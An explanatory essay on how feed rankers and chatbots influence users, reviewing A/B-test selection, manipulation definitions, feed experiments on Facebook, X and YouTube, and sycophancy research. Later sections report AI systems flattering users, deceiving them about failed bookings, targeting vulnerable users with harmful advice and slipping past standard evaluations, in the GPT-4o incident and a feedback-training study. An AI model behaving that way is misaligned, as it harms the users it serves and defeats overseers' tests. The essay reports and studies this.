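Many feeds rank posts with models that optimize only one step ahead, so Russell's argument applies to them only if something else optimizes for longer-term effects. The outer loop, the slower process in which engineers use A/B tests to choose which version of a system to keep, might do this. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) suggests that repeated retraining and tuning could push even a short-term model towards whatever long-term influence is most profitable. The process resembles population-based training because engineers give different versions to different users, keep the version that does best and build the next round from it.

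Companies do select recommenders for long-term results. *Measuring the Business Value of Recommender Systems* (2019) describes tests that focus on whether customers stay, using engagement as a proxy. Kuaishou measured return visits when it tested OneRec. Suppose a company tests two one-step models, neither of which predicts long-term behaviour, and one happens to show more clips that turn casual viewers into devoted fans. If fans return more often, the company will launch that model, and its engineers will see the rise in return visits but not the change in users that caused it.

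A test can only detect changes in users that appear before it ends, and many tests are short. Kuaishou's lasted about a week, probably too short for most tastes to change. Short tests can also be misleading. *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (2024) presents a mathematical model in which improving recommendations and gaining users go together in the long run, but during a test, measured quality and the share of users who leave can give contradictory signals. For example, a version that keeps lukewarm users from leaving may lower average satisfaction, because the average now includes them. People used to an old system may also dislike unfamiliar recommendations at first, which would count against a version that slowly changes their tastes.

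Longer tests remove some of these obstacles, but they don't always favour versions that change users. In Facebook's two-year comparison, removing penalties on low-quality posts made people less active in the end. Selecting for retention can therefore also eliminate versions whose influence eventually drives people away. Population-based training also selected more powerfully than most companies can. It copied entire trained models, in some experiments among 1,000 learners and after every step. A company that runs week-long tests one after another gets 52 rounds a year, although it can run many tests in parallel.

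An ordinary A/B test can't distinguish a version that changes its users from one that matches them better, because both can raise retention. To tell them apart, a company could move both groups to the same feed after the test and compare their choices. A lasting difference would mean that one version had changed what its users wanted or knew. A company could also try its own form of context swapping by reassigning users to different versions every day, so that no version benefits from changes it has caused. But it then couldn't measure slow effects it wants to know about, such as the loss of trust from clickbait.

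The unit tests show that an outer loop can reveal an incentive that ordinary training hides, and companies select versions partly by how often people return. No comparable evidence shows that this selection has changed what users want on a real platform. Carroll and colleagues conclude only that nobody can rule out AI systems learning to manipulate people without their designers' intent.

### What manipulation requires

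Influence alone isn't manipulation, since a feed that teaches someone to repair a bicycle also influences them. Carroll and colleagues identify four features that definitions of manipulation draw on: an incentive to change the person, intent, covertness, and harm. An incentive isn't enough for manipulation, because a system may fail to act on it, and it isn't strictly necessary, because a system that acts at random could still mislead someone.

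Manipulation differs from persuasion and coercion in that it is usually covert. An app is persuading a user if he knows it is trying to change his mind and is happy to let it. It is coercing him if he knows and objects but has no acceptable alternative. Manipulation typically works because he doesn't know, though not always. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Tomei and Gorman, 2023) gives the example of guilt trips, which can work on people who see exactly what is happening.

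Harm is harder to define, because people disagree about which changes are good. The 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues describes Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her sofa. She doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise, but after exercising she is glad of the nudge and wants more. Her ratings before and after are identical to Bob's. Many people would approve of Diana's nudge and object to the conspiracy theories in Bob's case, but no formula that uses only the ratings can distinguish the two.

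Platforms could get some of the missing information by asking users. Carroll and colleagues suggest that Meta could ask people how much time they want to spend on Facebook next month, and that platforms could ask users whether they approve of a change after it has happened. Asking beforehand is safer, because someone who has been converted to a belief is likely to approve of the conversion.

Whether manipulation requires intent is the most disputed point. Carroll and colleagues say that a system has intent if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. This definition doesn't require a mind, and it excludes accidents, such as a harmful clip that a recommender shows while exploring at random. However, researchers have no agreed way to measure this kind of intent. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests looking instead at the designers'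 intentions or the product's purpose, or asking whether the effect was foreseeable, as in negligence law.

The outer loop is a good reason not to require intent. Suppose the model that creates devoted fans wins its A/B test. The model did not plan beyond the next clip, and the engineers may have wanted only more return visits, so it would be hard to find anyone who intended to change users. But the result was not an accident, because a different version would have won if creating fans had not raised retention. This reasoning applies Kasirzadeh and Evans's test to the company's whole selection process instead of to one model.

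The sleep reminders would not meet that standard, since the company didn't choose them for the extra viewing they caused. If the standard were foreseeability, a company that ran the same reminders again would meet it. Luo and colleagues have published the result, so the company could expect people to stay up later.

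## What experiments show about effects on users

A recommender can have an incentive to change its users without changing them much. To measure what feeds do to people, researchers have to alter what real users see and compare the outcomes. An algorithm's effect is the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened under an alternative, so its size depends on the alternative chosen.

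*Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015) gives the example of a shopper who visits Amazon for winter gloves and clicks on a recommended hat. Analysts who simply counted such clicks credited recommenders with 10% to 30% of a site's activity and revenue. But if the shopper would have searched for a hat anyway, the recommender had no effect on that visit.

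Experiments usually compare a social media feed with a chronological feed, a different ranking or no platform at all. The first comparison measures what the ranking adds. The second measures the effect of a design choice, such as awarding more points for replies. The third measures the combined effect of everything about the app, including messages from friends and lost sleep.

Amplification is the amount by which a ranking increases exposure to some kind of content over a stated baseline:

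amplification = share of the feed under the ranking ÷ share under the baseline

In late 2020, Facebook's feed showed people less content from untrustworthy sources than a chronological feed did, but more than a feed without reshared posts. According to NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023), untrustworthy sources supplied about 2.6% of what people saw. That content increased by 68.8% when researchers switched people to a chronological feed, and fell by 30.6% when they removed reshared posts instead.

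| Baseline | Approximate share from untrustworthy sources | Amplification by Facebook's normal feed |
|---|---|---|
| Chronological feed | 4.4% | 0.59 |
| Ranked feed without reshared posts | 1.8% | 1.44 |

Someone could therefore truthfully report that Facebook's ranking cut untrustworthy content by 41%, or that Facebook's design raised it by 44%. A baseline can also be hypothetical. *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* compares the videos that TikTok recommended to bots with the mix it would be expected to recommend based only on measures such as views, likes and shares. This tests whether a political skew goes beyond what the popularity of each side's videos would explain.

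Amplification refers only to what people see. A user could see twice as many political posts as before without changing any opinions, so researchers have to measure effects on attitudes separately.

### Facebook and Instagram in the 2020 election

The largest experiments on attitudes came from a collaboration between Meta and 17 outside academics during the 2020 US presidential election. Meta could reject a proposed design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons, and could not block the results. Between late September and late December, the researchers changed the feeds of randomly chosen volunteers in three experiments and surveyed them about politics. The table combines figures from NYU's summary, Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023), and *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* by Nyhan, Settle and colleagues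 (2023).

| Change to the feed | Participants | What people saw as a result |
|---|---|---|
| Newest posts first | About 23,000 on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram | On Facebook, 15.2% more political content and 43% less uncivil content |
| No reshared posts | About 23,000 on Facebook | Less than half as much political news |
| Fewer posts from like-minded sources | 23,377 on Facebook | Like-minded sources supplied 36.2% of posts instead of 53.7% |

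None of these changes detectably affected hostility towards the opposing party (affective polarisation) or the other main political attitudes. Removing reshared posts did reduce people's knowledge of the news, because reshares had brought them more trustworthy reporting than untrustworthy.

The like-minded experiment tested the idea of an echo chamber, in which people hear only from their own side. Nyhan and colleagues found that such feeds were uncommon, since only about a fifth of American users got more than 75% of their posts from like-minded sources. For the treatment group, Facebook lowered the ranking of everything posted by friends, pages and groups that shared the participant's politics, including non-political posts such as holiday photographs. On a typical day, like-minded posts fell from 143 out of 267 to 92 out of 255. More of the posts that replaced them came from politically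 mixed sources than from political opponents.

Seven of the eight main attitude measures moved by no more than 0.03 standard deviations, and the researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 or more on all eight. This is good evidence that three months with fewer like-minded posts would not make American politics noticeably less polarised, but much weaker evidence about whether Facebook had already polarised people.

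One reason is that the change in political content was small. Only about 7% of what a typical user saw was political, so removing 51 like-minded posts a day would remove perhaps three or four political ones. Participants could also still get political content from television and friends, and most had presumably formed their opinions before the experiment began. Nyhan and colleagues chose for ethical reasons to reduce like-minded content rather than increase it, and warn that an increase might have a larger effect.

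Meta also changed the comparison group's feed during the experiments. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) points out that Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's ranking around the election to limit misinformation about voter fraud. In a separate set of Meta data, Bagchi and colleagues found that the untrustworthy share of news views fell by about 24% after the election. If the emergency changes caused that fall and had applied throughout the experiment, Facebook's ranking without them would have shown people about 22% less untrustworthy content than a chronological feed, instead of 41% less.

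That correction is probably too large, because the chronological-feed experiment began about six weeks before the election and Bagchi and colleagues defined untrustworthy content differently. Still, the experiment partly compared a chronological feed with an algorithm that was showing less untrustworthy content than usual.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

The chronological-feed experiment removed the algorithm for people who were already using it. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested both removing the algorithm and introducing it. In 2023 X let users choose between the algorithmic For You feed and a chronological one called Following, so the researchers didn't need the company's cooperation. They recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov, randomly assigned each to one of the two feeds and paid them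 to stay on it for about seven weeks that summer.

Of the 4,965 people who completed the final survey, 1,206 had started on the chronological feed and 3,759 on the algorithmic one. The table compares people who switched feeds with people who started on the same feed and stayed on it. The brackets give 95% confidence intervals, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on (percentage points) | Algorithm switched off |
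|---|---|---|
| Uses X at least as much as before | +5.2 (0.7 to 9.7) | −1.6 |
| Shares Republicans' policy priorities | +4.7 (0.7 to 8.7) | +0.9 |
| Considers the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 (0.8 to 10.2) | −1.0 |
| Lacks a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 (1.8 to 13.0) | −0.8 |
| Follows any conservative account | +3.7 (0.5 to 7.0) | +0.2 |
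| Follows any political activist | +2.3 (−0.1 to 4.8) | −0.7 |

Switching the algorithm off had no statistically significant effect on any of these outcomes, but switching it on raised the share of people who considered the Trump investigations unacceptable from about 20% to 25%. The true effect could be anywhere from less than one point to ten. The evidence is stronger for an index combining all the questions on policy and current events, which shifted 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (0.04 to 0.21). That shift is small by the usual convention, but chance alone would rarely produce one that large.

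The algorithm seems to have moved opinions on issues in the news, but neither switch had a detectable effect on which party people identified with or on affective polarisation (dislike of the other side). Opinions shifted mainly among Republicans and independents and hardly at all among Democrats, but Gauthier and colleagues say their sample is too small to test such differences reliably.

To see what the algorithm promoted, the researchers had some participants run a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in their For You and chronological feeds. Conservative posts were about 20% more common in For You, and liberal posts about 3% more common. Posts by political activists were 27% more common, while those by news organisations were 58% less common. The chronological feed shows posts from accounts that people already follow, so these comparisons don't show whether For You favours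 conservatives relative to everything posted on X.

### Why switching off may show nothing

An algorithm's effects on people can last after they stop using it. The man from the bus stop, who normally reads X chronologically, might try For You for a few weeks and follow a campaigner who wants to abolish parking fines. When he goes back to the chronological feed, he would still see the campaigner's posts, because that feed shows everyone he follows. A researcher who measured only the switch back might find little change in his reading or opinions and wrongly conclude that the algorithm had never affected him.

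Gauthier and colleagues propose that a change in users' chronological feeds explains their results. By the end of the experiment, people who had switched the algorithm on would have seen 9.0 percentage points more conservative posts (2.6 to 15.5) even in their chronological feeds than people who had never switched. The researchers found no comparable change among people who switched it off.

Opinions could also persist without the influence of followed accounts, since people who have found an argument convincing don't forget it when the feed changes. And the two groups of users may differ. People on the chronological feed had chosen it over the default, and they were slightly older, more educated and more interested in hard news. The results held when the researchers reweighted the groups to make them similar, but reweighting can't account for traits the survey didn't measure, such as a desire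 for control.

The combined political index gives fairly strong evidence that switching off did not simply reverse the effect of switching on. An exact reversal would have moved the index by −0.12 standard deviations, but it moved by +0.02. That gap is nearly three times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. This comparison is needed because a significant effect in one group and a non-significant effect in the other don't by themselves establish that the effects differ.

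The experiment didn't switch the algorithm on and later off for the same people, so it can't confirm that followed accounts preserve the effect. A direct test would give users of the chronological feed the algorithm for seven weeks, take it away from a random half and survey everyone some months later. It could also unfollow the newly followed accounts for some participants, with their permission.

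Lasting effects could explain the Meta experiment's null result, since its participants had used ranked feeds before it began. But X also appears to be more political than Facebook. About half of the posts that Gauthier and colleagues recorded on X were political, compared with 13.5% of posts on Facebook in the 2020 study. An algorithm that changes which political posts people see can therefore change more of the feed on X.

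In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), four academics praised the study's design and questioned how far its results apply. Celia Díaz Catalán, a sociologist at the Complutense University of Madrid, noted that the study doesn't cover new X users or longer-term effects, and that X keeps changing its algorithm. X has since rebuilt its ranking system, so people no longer use the one Gauthier and colleagues tested.

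Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, argued that the effects seem to arise through engagement and amplification "rather than through direct ideological persuasion". In his view, the algorithm promoted the most engaging content, which happened to be conservative in the United States in 2023 but might have other politics elsewhere. Some users' opinions did change, but his explanation is a good reason not to infer that X intended this or that feeds push people to the right in general.

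### Moving hostile posts up and down

Gauthier and colleagues compared whole feeds, which differ in many ways at once. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, changed only one aspect of X's For You feed. *Science* published a version of the study in 2025, but the figures here come from the 2024 preprint.

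Participants installed a browser extension that sent their feed to the researchers' server before they saw it. A language model there picked out the political posts and checked each for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between parties. The researchers counted a post as hostile if it had at least four of these features. By this standard, about a third of the political posts and a tenth of the whole feed were hostile.

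The researchers ran two experiments in parallel, each with its own control group. In one, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feed, which cut participants' exposure by 91%. In the other, it added hostile posts that matched the participant's politics, which raised exposure by 23%. The changes began after three days of normal use and lasted a week. In all, 1,256 Americans completed the study in the summer of 2024.

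The main outcome was how warmly people felt towards supporters of the opposing party, on a scale from 0 to 100. Reducing hostile posts raised warmth by 2.11 degrees (0.15 to 4.06), and adding them lowered it by 2.48 (0.17 to 4.79). Piccardi and colleagues compare each effect to about three years of change in American attitudes. The comparison gives a sense of the effects' size but not of how long they last, because the national change has lasted, while the researchers took their final measurement the day after the experiment ended.

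Feelings during use changed more clearly. In short surveys that the extension placed in the feed, people who saw fewer hostile posts rated their anger about 5 points lower on a 100-point scale and their sadness almost 4 points lower. Adding hostile posts raised both ratings by similar amounts. Neither effect was detectable in the final survey, so the changes in mood probably passed quickly.

Most participants (74%) said they hadn't noticed the extension affecting their experience of X, so they were less likely to be giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. A researcher quoted by Science Media Centre Spain cautioned that the experiment took place at the most heated stage of an election, among people whose feeds were already full of politics. The effects may be smaller at quieter times.

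These results are compatible with Gauthier and colleagues' finding that the algorithm as a whole didn't affect affective polarisation. The extension removed nine tenths of the hostile posts, whereas switching to a chronological feed replaces one mixture of hostile and friendly posts with another. X's algorithmic feed may therefore contain material that makes people dislike their opponents, while the chronological feed contains too much of the same material for switching to make a measurable difference.

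The study by Piccardi and colleagues was too small to show whether reducing hostile posts lowers engagement. People who saw fewer hostile posts liked 4.15% of posts instead of 4.96% and reposted 0.46% instead of 0.74%. These falls of 16% and 38% were not statistically significant, and the researchers suggest that a platform could adopt their method with little loss of engagement. But even small losses matter to platforms, so a company would want a far larger test before concluding that the method doesn't reduce engagement.

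### YouTube and extreme videos

Many concerns about YouTube involve a "rabbit hole", in which recommendations become more extreme the longer someone watches. Early studies gave some support to this idea. In one experiment described in the *Systematic review* of research on YouTube recommendations, software started from videos about martial arts and tiny houses, followed the recommendations, and arrived at conspiracy theories. Another study in the review found that YouTube recommended fewer conspiracy videos over time, so results from one year may not hold in the next.

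More recent studies use automated accounts on a much larger scale. For *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (2023), Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues trained 100,000 accounts by having each watch 100 videos with a particular political slant. Each account then followed YouTube's "up next" recommendations for about twenty videos. The researchers placed videos on a scale from −1 (very left) to +1 (very right).

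YouTube mostly recommended videos that matched an account's politics, but the recommendations became only slightly more extreme as the accounts watched more. Their average slant went from −0.75 to −0.79 for the very left accounts and from 0.77 to 0.79 for the very right ones. Channels that earlier researchers had classed as conspiratorial, extremist or otherwise problematic never supplied more than 2.5% of recommendations, though their share also grew with viewing.

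Even so, over 32% of the accounts encountered at least one such recommendation, as did up to 40% of the very right accounts. Even with only a 2.5% chance at each step, someone who follows twenty recommendations has about a 40% chance of encountering at least one problematic channel.

Haroon and colleagues measured what YouTube recommends, but not whether people would have watched something worse without the recommendations. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) compared the recommendations with people's real viewing histories in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*. For each of 125 people, four bots watched the same 60 videos from that person's history. One bot then watched the person's next 60 videos as a baseline, while the other three chose only from YouTube's recommendations, each by a different rule.

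The bots that followed YouTube's recommendations watched videos that were less partisan than those watched by the bot that copied a person's viewing, and the gap was largest for people who watched the most far-right content. In another test, bots with a far-right history switched to moderate videos. Far-right recommendations almost disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos, though they lasted longer on the homepage. Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that since YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019, viewing has mostly reflected users' own preferences, and that recommendations have a moderating effect, if any.

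That conclusion may overstate users' independence. The bots copied the histories of people who had already been using YouTube's recommender, which may have influenced what those people looked for. If the recommender had led someone to a far-right channel in January and he returned on his own in June, the study would count the June visit as his own preference. The study shows that following recommendations from then on would moderate his viewing, but it doesn't show what he would have watched if YouTube had never recommended anything.

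Audits have also produced conflicting results about which way YouTube's recommendations lean. One is titled *YouTube's recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States*, while an earlier study that used real people's accounts found a centre-right bias for everyone. The two studies used different accounts, starting points and ways of classifying videos, so it is hard to state YouTube's overall political slant without describing how it was measured.

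Only experiments with people can show whether slanted recommendations persuade anyone, because bots don't have opinions to change. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four such experiments with 8,883 people. The researchers built a site that resembled YouTube and filled it with real videos about gun control or the minimum wage. In three of the experiments, participants watched a first video and then chose up to four more, each time from four recommendations. For some participants, two of the four recommendations agreed with the previous video and two opposed it. For others, three agreed and one opposed it.

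The slanted recommendations affected what people watched. Among liberals, the liberal share of the videos chosen was 6 percentage points higher with slanted recommendations than with balanced ones, and among conservatives it was 12 points lower. The recommendations had little effect on attitudes. The few significant effects on policy opinions were 0.03 to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, and they appeared in only one of the three experiments. In a fourth experiment, the researchers imitated a rabbit hole by assigning some people a sequence of increasingly extreme videos about the minimum wage. They found no consistent polarising effect across the four experiments.

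A session lasted 23 minutes on average, which is long for a laboratory study of persuasion but short compared with years of watching YouTube. The first video changed the attitudes of moderates, so the experiments could detect persuasion. Attitudes on the two topics may be unusually hard to change, since most Americans have heard the arguments about guns many times. Liu and colleagues say that they can't rule out effects from long exposure or on small groups of vulnerable people.

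The YouTube evidence therefore counts against the idea that recommendations routinely lead ordinary viewers to extremes, at least since 2019. *Consensus or conflict?*, a review of research on recommenders and polarisation, likewise finds more support for the idea that recommenders narrow what people see than for the idea that they confine people entirely to one point of view.

### Well-being and leaving the platform

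Evidence on well-being often concerns social media as a whole rather than its algorithms. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being*, whose title states its main findings, is about the effects of using Facebook at all. In earlier experiments, researchers paid people to deactivate their accounts. Someone who leaves Facebook stops seeing ranked posts, but also stops getting birthday reminders, arguing with relatives there and spending time on the app, so a change in mood can't be attributed to any one of these.

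Experiments that change only the feed have found less. Gauthier and colleagues detected no effect on well-being from switching X's algorithm on or off. Piccardi and colleagues recorded changes in anger and sadness, but these didn't show up in their final survey. These studies lasted weeks and involved adults, so they can't exclude slower effects or effects on children.

The same distinction applies to politics. Deactivating Facebook reduced political polarisation in a 2018 experiment that Gauthier and colleagues cite, but removing only the ranking two years later did not. This fits their theory, because people who deactivate their accounts also stop seeing the people the algorithm led them to follow. The results would also make sense if the polarisation came from friends' posts, which appear in any kind of feed.

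### Effects that these experiments can miss

An average can hide a large effect on a few people. If Facebook's ranking moved 1% of users by a full standard deviation towards extreme views and did not affect anyone else, the average would move by 0.01 standard deviations. Nyhan and colleagues' experiment, one of the largest, could reliably detect an average change in affective polarisation of about 0.02, so it would probably miss this effect. Yet 1% of Facebook's American users in 2020 was more than two million people. The researchers found no significant effects in the many subgroups they checked, but such checks help only if the vulnerable people share a trait that the researchers measured.

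All these experiments relied on volunteers, who differed from other users. In the 2020 chronological-feed study, participants who kept the normal algorithm spent 73% more time on the platforms than the average monthly user, so they were probably more exposed to the feed than most people. But the people most at risk may also be the least likely to take part. Someone who distrusts universities and believes that the election was stolen, for example, might well decline an invitation from academics to install tracking software.

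Experiments that randomly assign individuals also miss effects that reach everyone. Suppose that ranking makes users one degree colder towards the other party through their own feeds, and another three degrees colder because politicians and journalists write angrier posts to suit the algorithm. Users switched to a chronological feed would still read the angrier posts, as would the comparison group. The experiment would therefore measure an effect of one degree, although ending ranking for everyone would eventually make users four degrees warmer.

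Milli and colleagues make this point about the 2020 experiments, and the Polish party that became more negative to suit Facebook's ranking is an example. Effects can also reach people who never open the app. Belén Laspra, a philosopher at the University of Oviedo who commented on the X study, notes that only about a fifth of American adults use X, but journalists and politicians carry what they see there into newspapers and other media.

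These wider effects could be larger than the ones researchers have measured, or could partly cancel them out. For example, publishers might put more effort into accuracy because a platform demotes false stories. To measure these effects, a company would have to change the ranking for everyone in randomly chosen cities or regions and wait long enough for politicians and publishers to adapt. Even then, posts written for one region's algorithm would reach readers in the others.

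## Chatbots that learn from their users' approval

A feed usually chooses among posts that already exist, but a chatbot writes a new answer for the person who asked. Suppose the man from the bus stop has shouted at a neighbour who complained about his bicycle in the stairwell. A feed might show him a stranger's rant about neighbours, while a chatbot can read his account of the quarrel, tell him he was right and draft a message to the neighbour.

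Like a feed, the chatbot reaches a user without anyone's approval, and only the company can withdraw it for everybody. The company can record how the user replies, whether they press the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, and whether they come back the next day. The user's reaction immediately affects the rest of the conversation, and it can affect later conversations in three other ways.

| Route | What it uses | When it operates | Whose answers change |
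|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Notes from his earlier conversations | Continually | His |
| Training | Many users' ratings and conversations | Between versions | Those of everyone who uses the next version |
| A/B tests | A test group's ratings and habits | Before a release | Those of everyone who gets the winning version |

A chatbot's memory adds information about a user to the model's input without changing its weights. OpenAI upgraded ChatGPT's memory system in June 2026, including for free users, according to *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier* (Bonifacic, 2026). Training on users' ratings does change the weights, so one person's ratings can affect other users. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) shows that a small amount of malicious feedback from ordinary users can be enough to make a model repeat false information to others.

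### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI connected all three routes to a failure in April 2025, when an update to its GPT-4o model made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it agreed with users too much or flattered them. The updated model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its second explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes what went wrong in training and testing.

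OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning with several reward signals, which rate answers for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. As with X's ranking score, the result depends on how much weight each signal gets. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

An example with invented numbers shows how an extra signal can change which answer wins. Suppose the existing signals give a frank answer about the quarrel 0.8 points and a flattering one 0.4, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.8. The frank answer wins by 1.3 to 1.2 if both sources count equally, but the flattering answer wins by 2.0 to 1.8 if the ratings count double.

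The update also included newer data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company had also seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, though it had no evidence that this happens broadly.

The results of OpenAI's offline tests, which run a model on prepared questions, generally looked good, but none of the offline tests required for a launch measured sycophancy. In the A/B test, the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it, though some of OpenAI's expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. The company launched it anyway because of the users' response, and later described the decision as "the wrong call". Users' ratings were part of both the training and the A/B test, so a model that had learned to win approval would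 probably win it from the test group too, which made the test a poor check on the training.

A New York Times investigation, which the Khaleej Times republished as *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, also reported that people were more likely to come back daily to this version. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought the version was too eager to keep conversations going. According to Slashdot's summary of the investigation, *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, OpenAI overruled the team when A/B tests showed that users kept returning.

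OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, and the quick rollback couldn't undo anything they had already done on the updated model's advice.

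OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release checks and to block launches over bad behaviour even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some models before release and to give long-term satisfaction much more weight when using feedback.

### Training on simulated approval

Five months before the update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) had tested what a model might learn from users' ratings alone. The starting model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that already had safety training. Language models played the users and rated the conversations. The researchers trained the model to give more answers like those rated thumbs-up and fewer like those rated thumbs-down, then collected new conversations with the updated model and repeated the process.

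They chose four settings in which a bad answer could win approval.

| Setting | What earned approval | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Talk about personal problems | Supporting a harmful wish | To encourage drug use, violence or theft |
| Booking a trip | Not mentioning that the booking had failed | To say it had succeeded, or to talk the user out of going |
| Advice on trying something harmful | A good experience after trying it | To leave out the risks |
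| Politics | Agreement | To agree with even extreme views |

At first, all the simulated users rewarded such answers. For the conversations about personal problems, the researchers then made only some users vulnerable in this way and had the rest reward good advice. Each conversation included a description of the user, which suggested that vulnerable users were gullible or overdependent and the others independent. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving the others appropriate advice. It also learned to do this when no user was described as gullible.

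Good ratings from the other 98% don't prevent this, because the model can treat users differently. Encouraging all of 100 users would displease 98 of them, but the model could please all 100 by encouraging only the two who are vulnerable. This behaviour is also easy to miss. Someone who read 50 random conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user, and standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity found no difference between this model and the original.

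Williams and colleagues tried two main remedies. Mixing in ordinary safety training data had little effect on the harmful advice, even when it made up 75% of the training data, but it improved the model's scores on the standard tests. A company that relied on those scores would have underestimated the problem. The other remedy used a second language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking setting the model went from lying about failed bookings to deceptively discouraging people from booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather in New York.

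In some tests the model also wrote out its reasoning, and it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. Williams and colleagues caution that this text may not reflect how the model arrives at an answer, so it is weak evidence of the intent that some definitions of manipulation require.

This experiment shows that training on approval can produce targeted harm, but not how often it does so in real products. No real users took part, and the researchers describe the feedback in the advice setting as unrealistic. They found similar behaviour in Google's Gemma-2 models, the largest of which had 27 billion weights, but these are also old by now. Training over longer conversations, of up to ten steps, didn't noticeably increase the harm, and the researchers attribute this to unstable training. Most of what the model learned required no long-term plan to change users, because it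 could exploit weaknesses they already had.

Researchers have since tested newer models with human participants. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) extends tests Google reported for Gemini 3 Pro, using experiments on public policy, finance and health in the United States, Britain and India. It separately measures how often a model uses manipulative techniques and whether people change their beliefs or decisions, including some decisions with real stakes. These experiments test finished models, so they don't show whether training a current model on users' ratings would teach it to target vulnerable people.

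### How flattery affects judgement

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They also gave the models posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose only posts where the forum had decided against the writer, so the human rate of siding with the writer was zero by design. The models sided with the writer in 51% of these cases, though the forum's verdict isn't always right.

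In the most realistic experiment, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with either a flattering chatbot or a franker one. Those who used the flattering one rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Two experiments with imagined quarrels found larger effects. Telling people that an answer came from an AI made no detectable difference.

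People nevertheless trusted the flattering chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. In the 2025 preprint by Cheng and colleagues, participants rated its answers about 9% higher in quality. The flattering model was also less likely to mention the other person in the quarrel or their point of view. If the man asks about his neighbour, a flattering answer might never mention that she may have trouble getting past the bicycle.

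Everyone in the 800-person experiment talked to an AI, so the franker chatbot may have caused part of the difference by persuading people they were wrong. The researchers also measured willingness to apologise, not actual apologies. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), whose title gives its main finding, reports five studies with 3,075 people. One of them followed people over time and included a group without an AI, which helps separate the effect of a flattering chatbot from that of a frank one.

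People may prefer a flattering chatbot even when they can tell that another is more useful. *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (Lee, 2026) describes an experiment by Hall and Hart in which 438 people discussed a relationship problem with a chatbot. Those who used an agreeable chatbot enjoyed it more and were keener to use it again, while those who used a challenging one felt they had learned more and wrote longer, more developed messages. A chatbot without special instructions had much the same effects as the agreeable one.

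Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, found a similar pattern with GPT-5.4-mini, a newer OpenAI model. They gave the model different instructions and measured how often it agreed with users' stated views and how often it was accurate when a simulated user kept pushing back.

| Instructions | Agreed with the user's stated view | Accurate under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Put accuracy first | 54.8% | 81.9% |
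| None | 71.7% | 59.6% |
| Put agreement first | 89.5% | 8.7% |

In experiments with about 200 people discussing policy and another 198 writing emails, participants found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the others. Making the model more flattering than its default didn't significantly improve its ratings. The instructions had no detectable effect on how often people changed their opinions or on the quality of their final emails. But each version had only about 50 people per experiment, so the researchers could easily have missed a modest effect.

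These studies suggest that flattery affects people's judgements of themselves more than their opinions on topics such as a four-day working week, though differences in models and methods could also explain the gap. They also suggest that users' ratings are a poor guide to accuracy. A company that trained GPT-5.4-mini on satisfaction alone would have a reason to move away from the model's most accurate version.

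### How a chatbot differs from a feed

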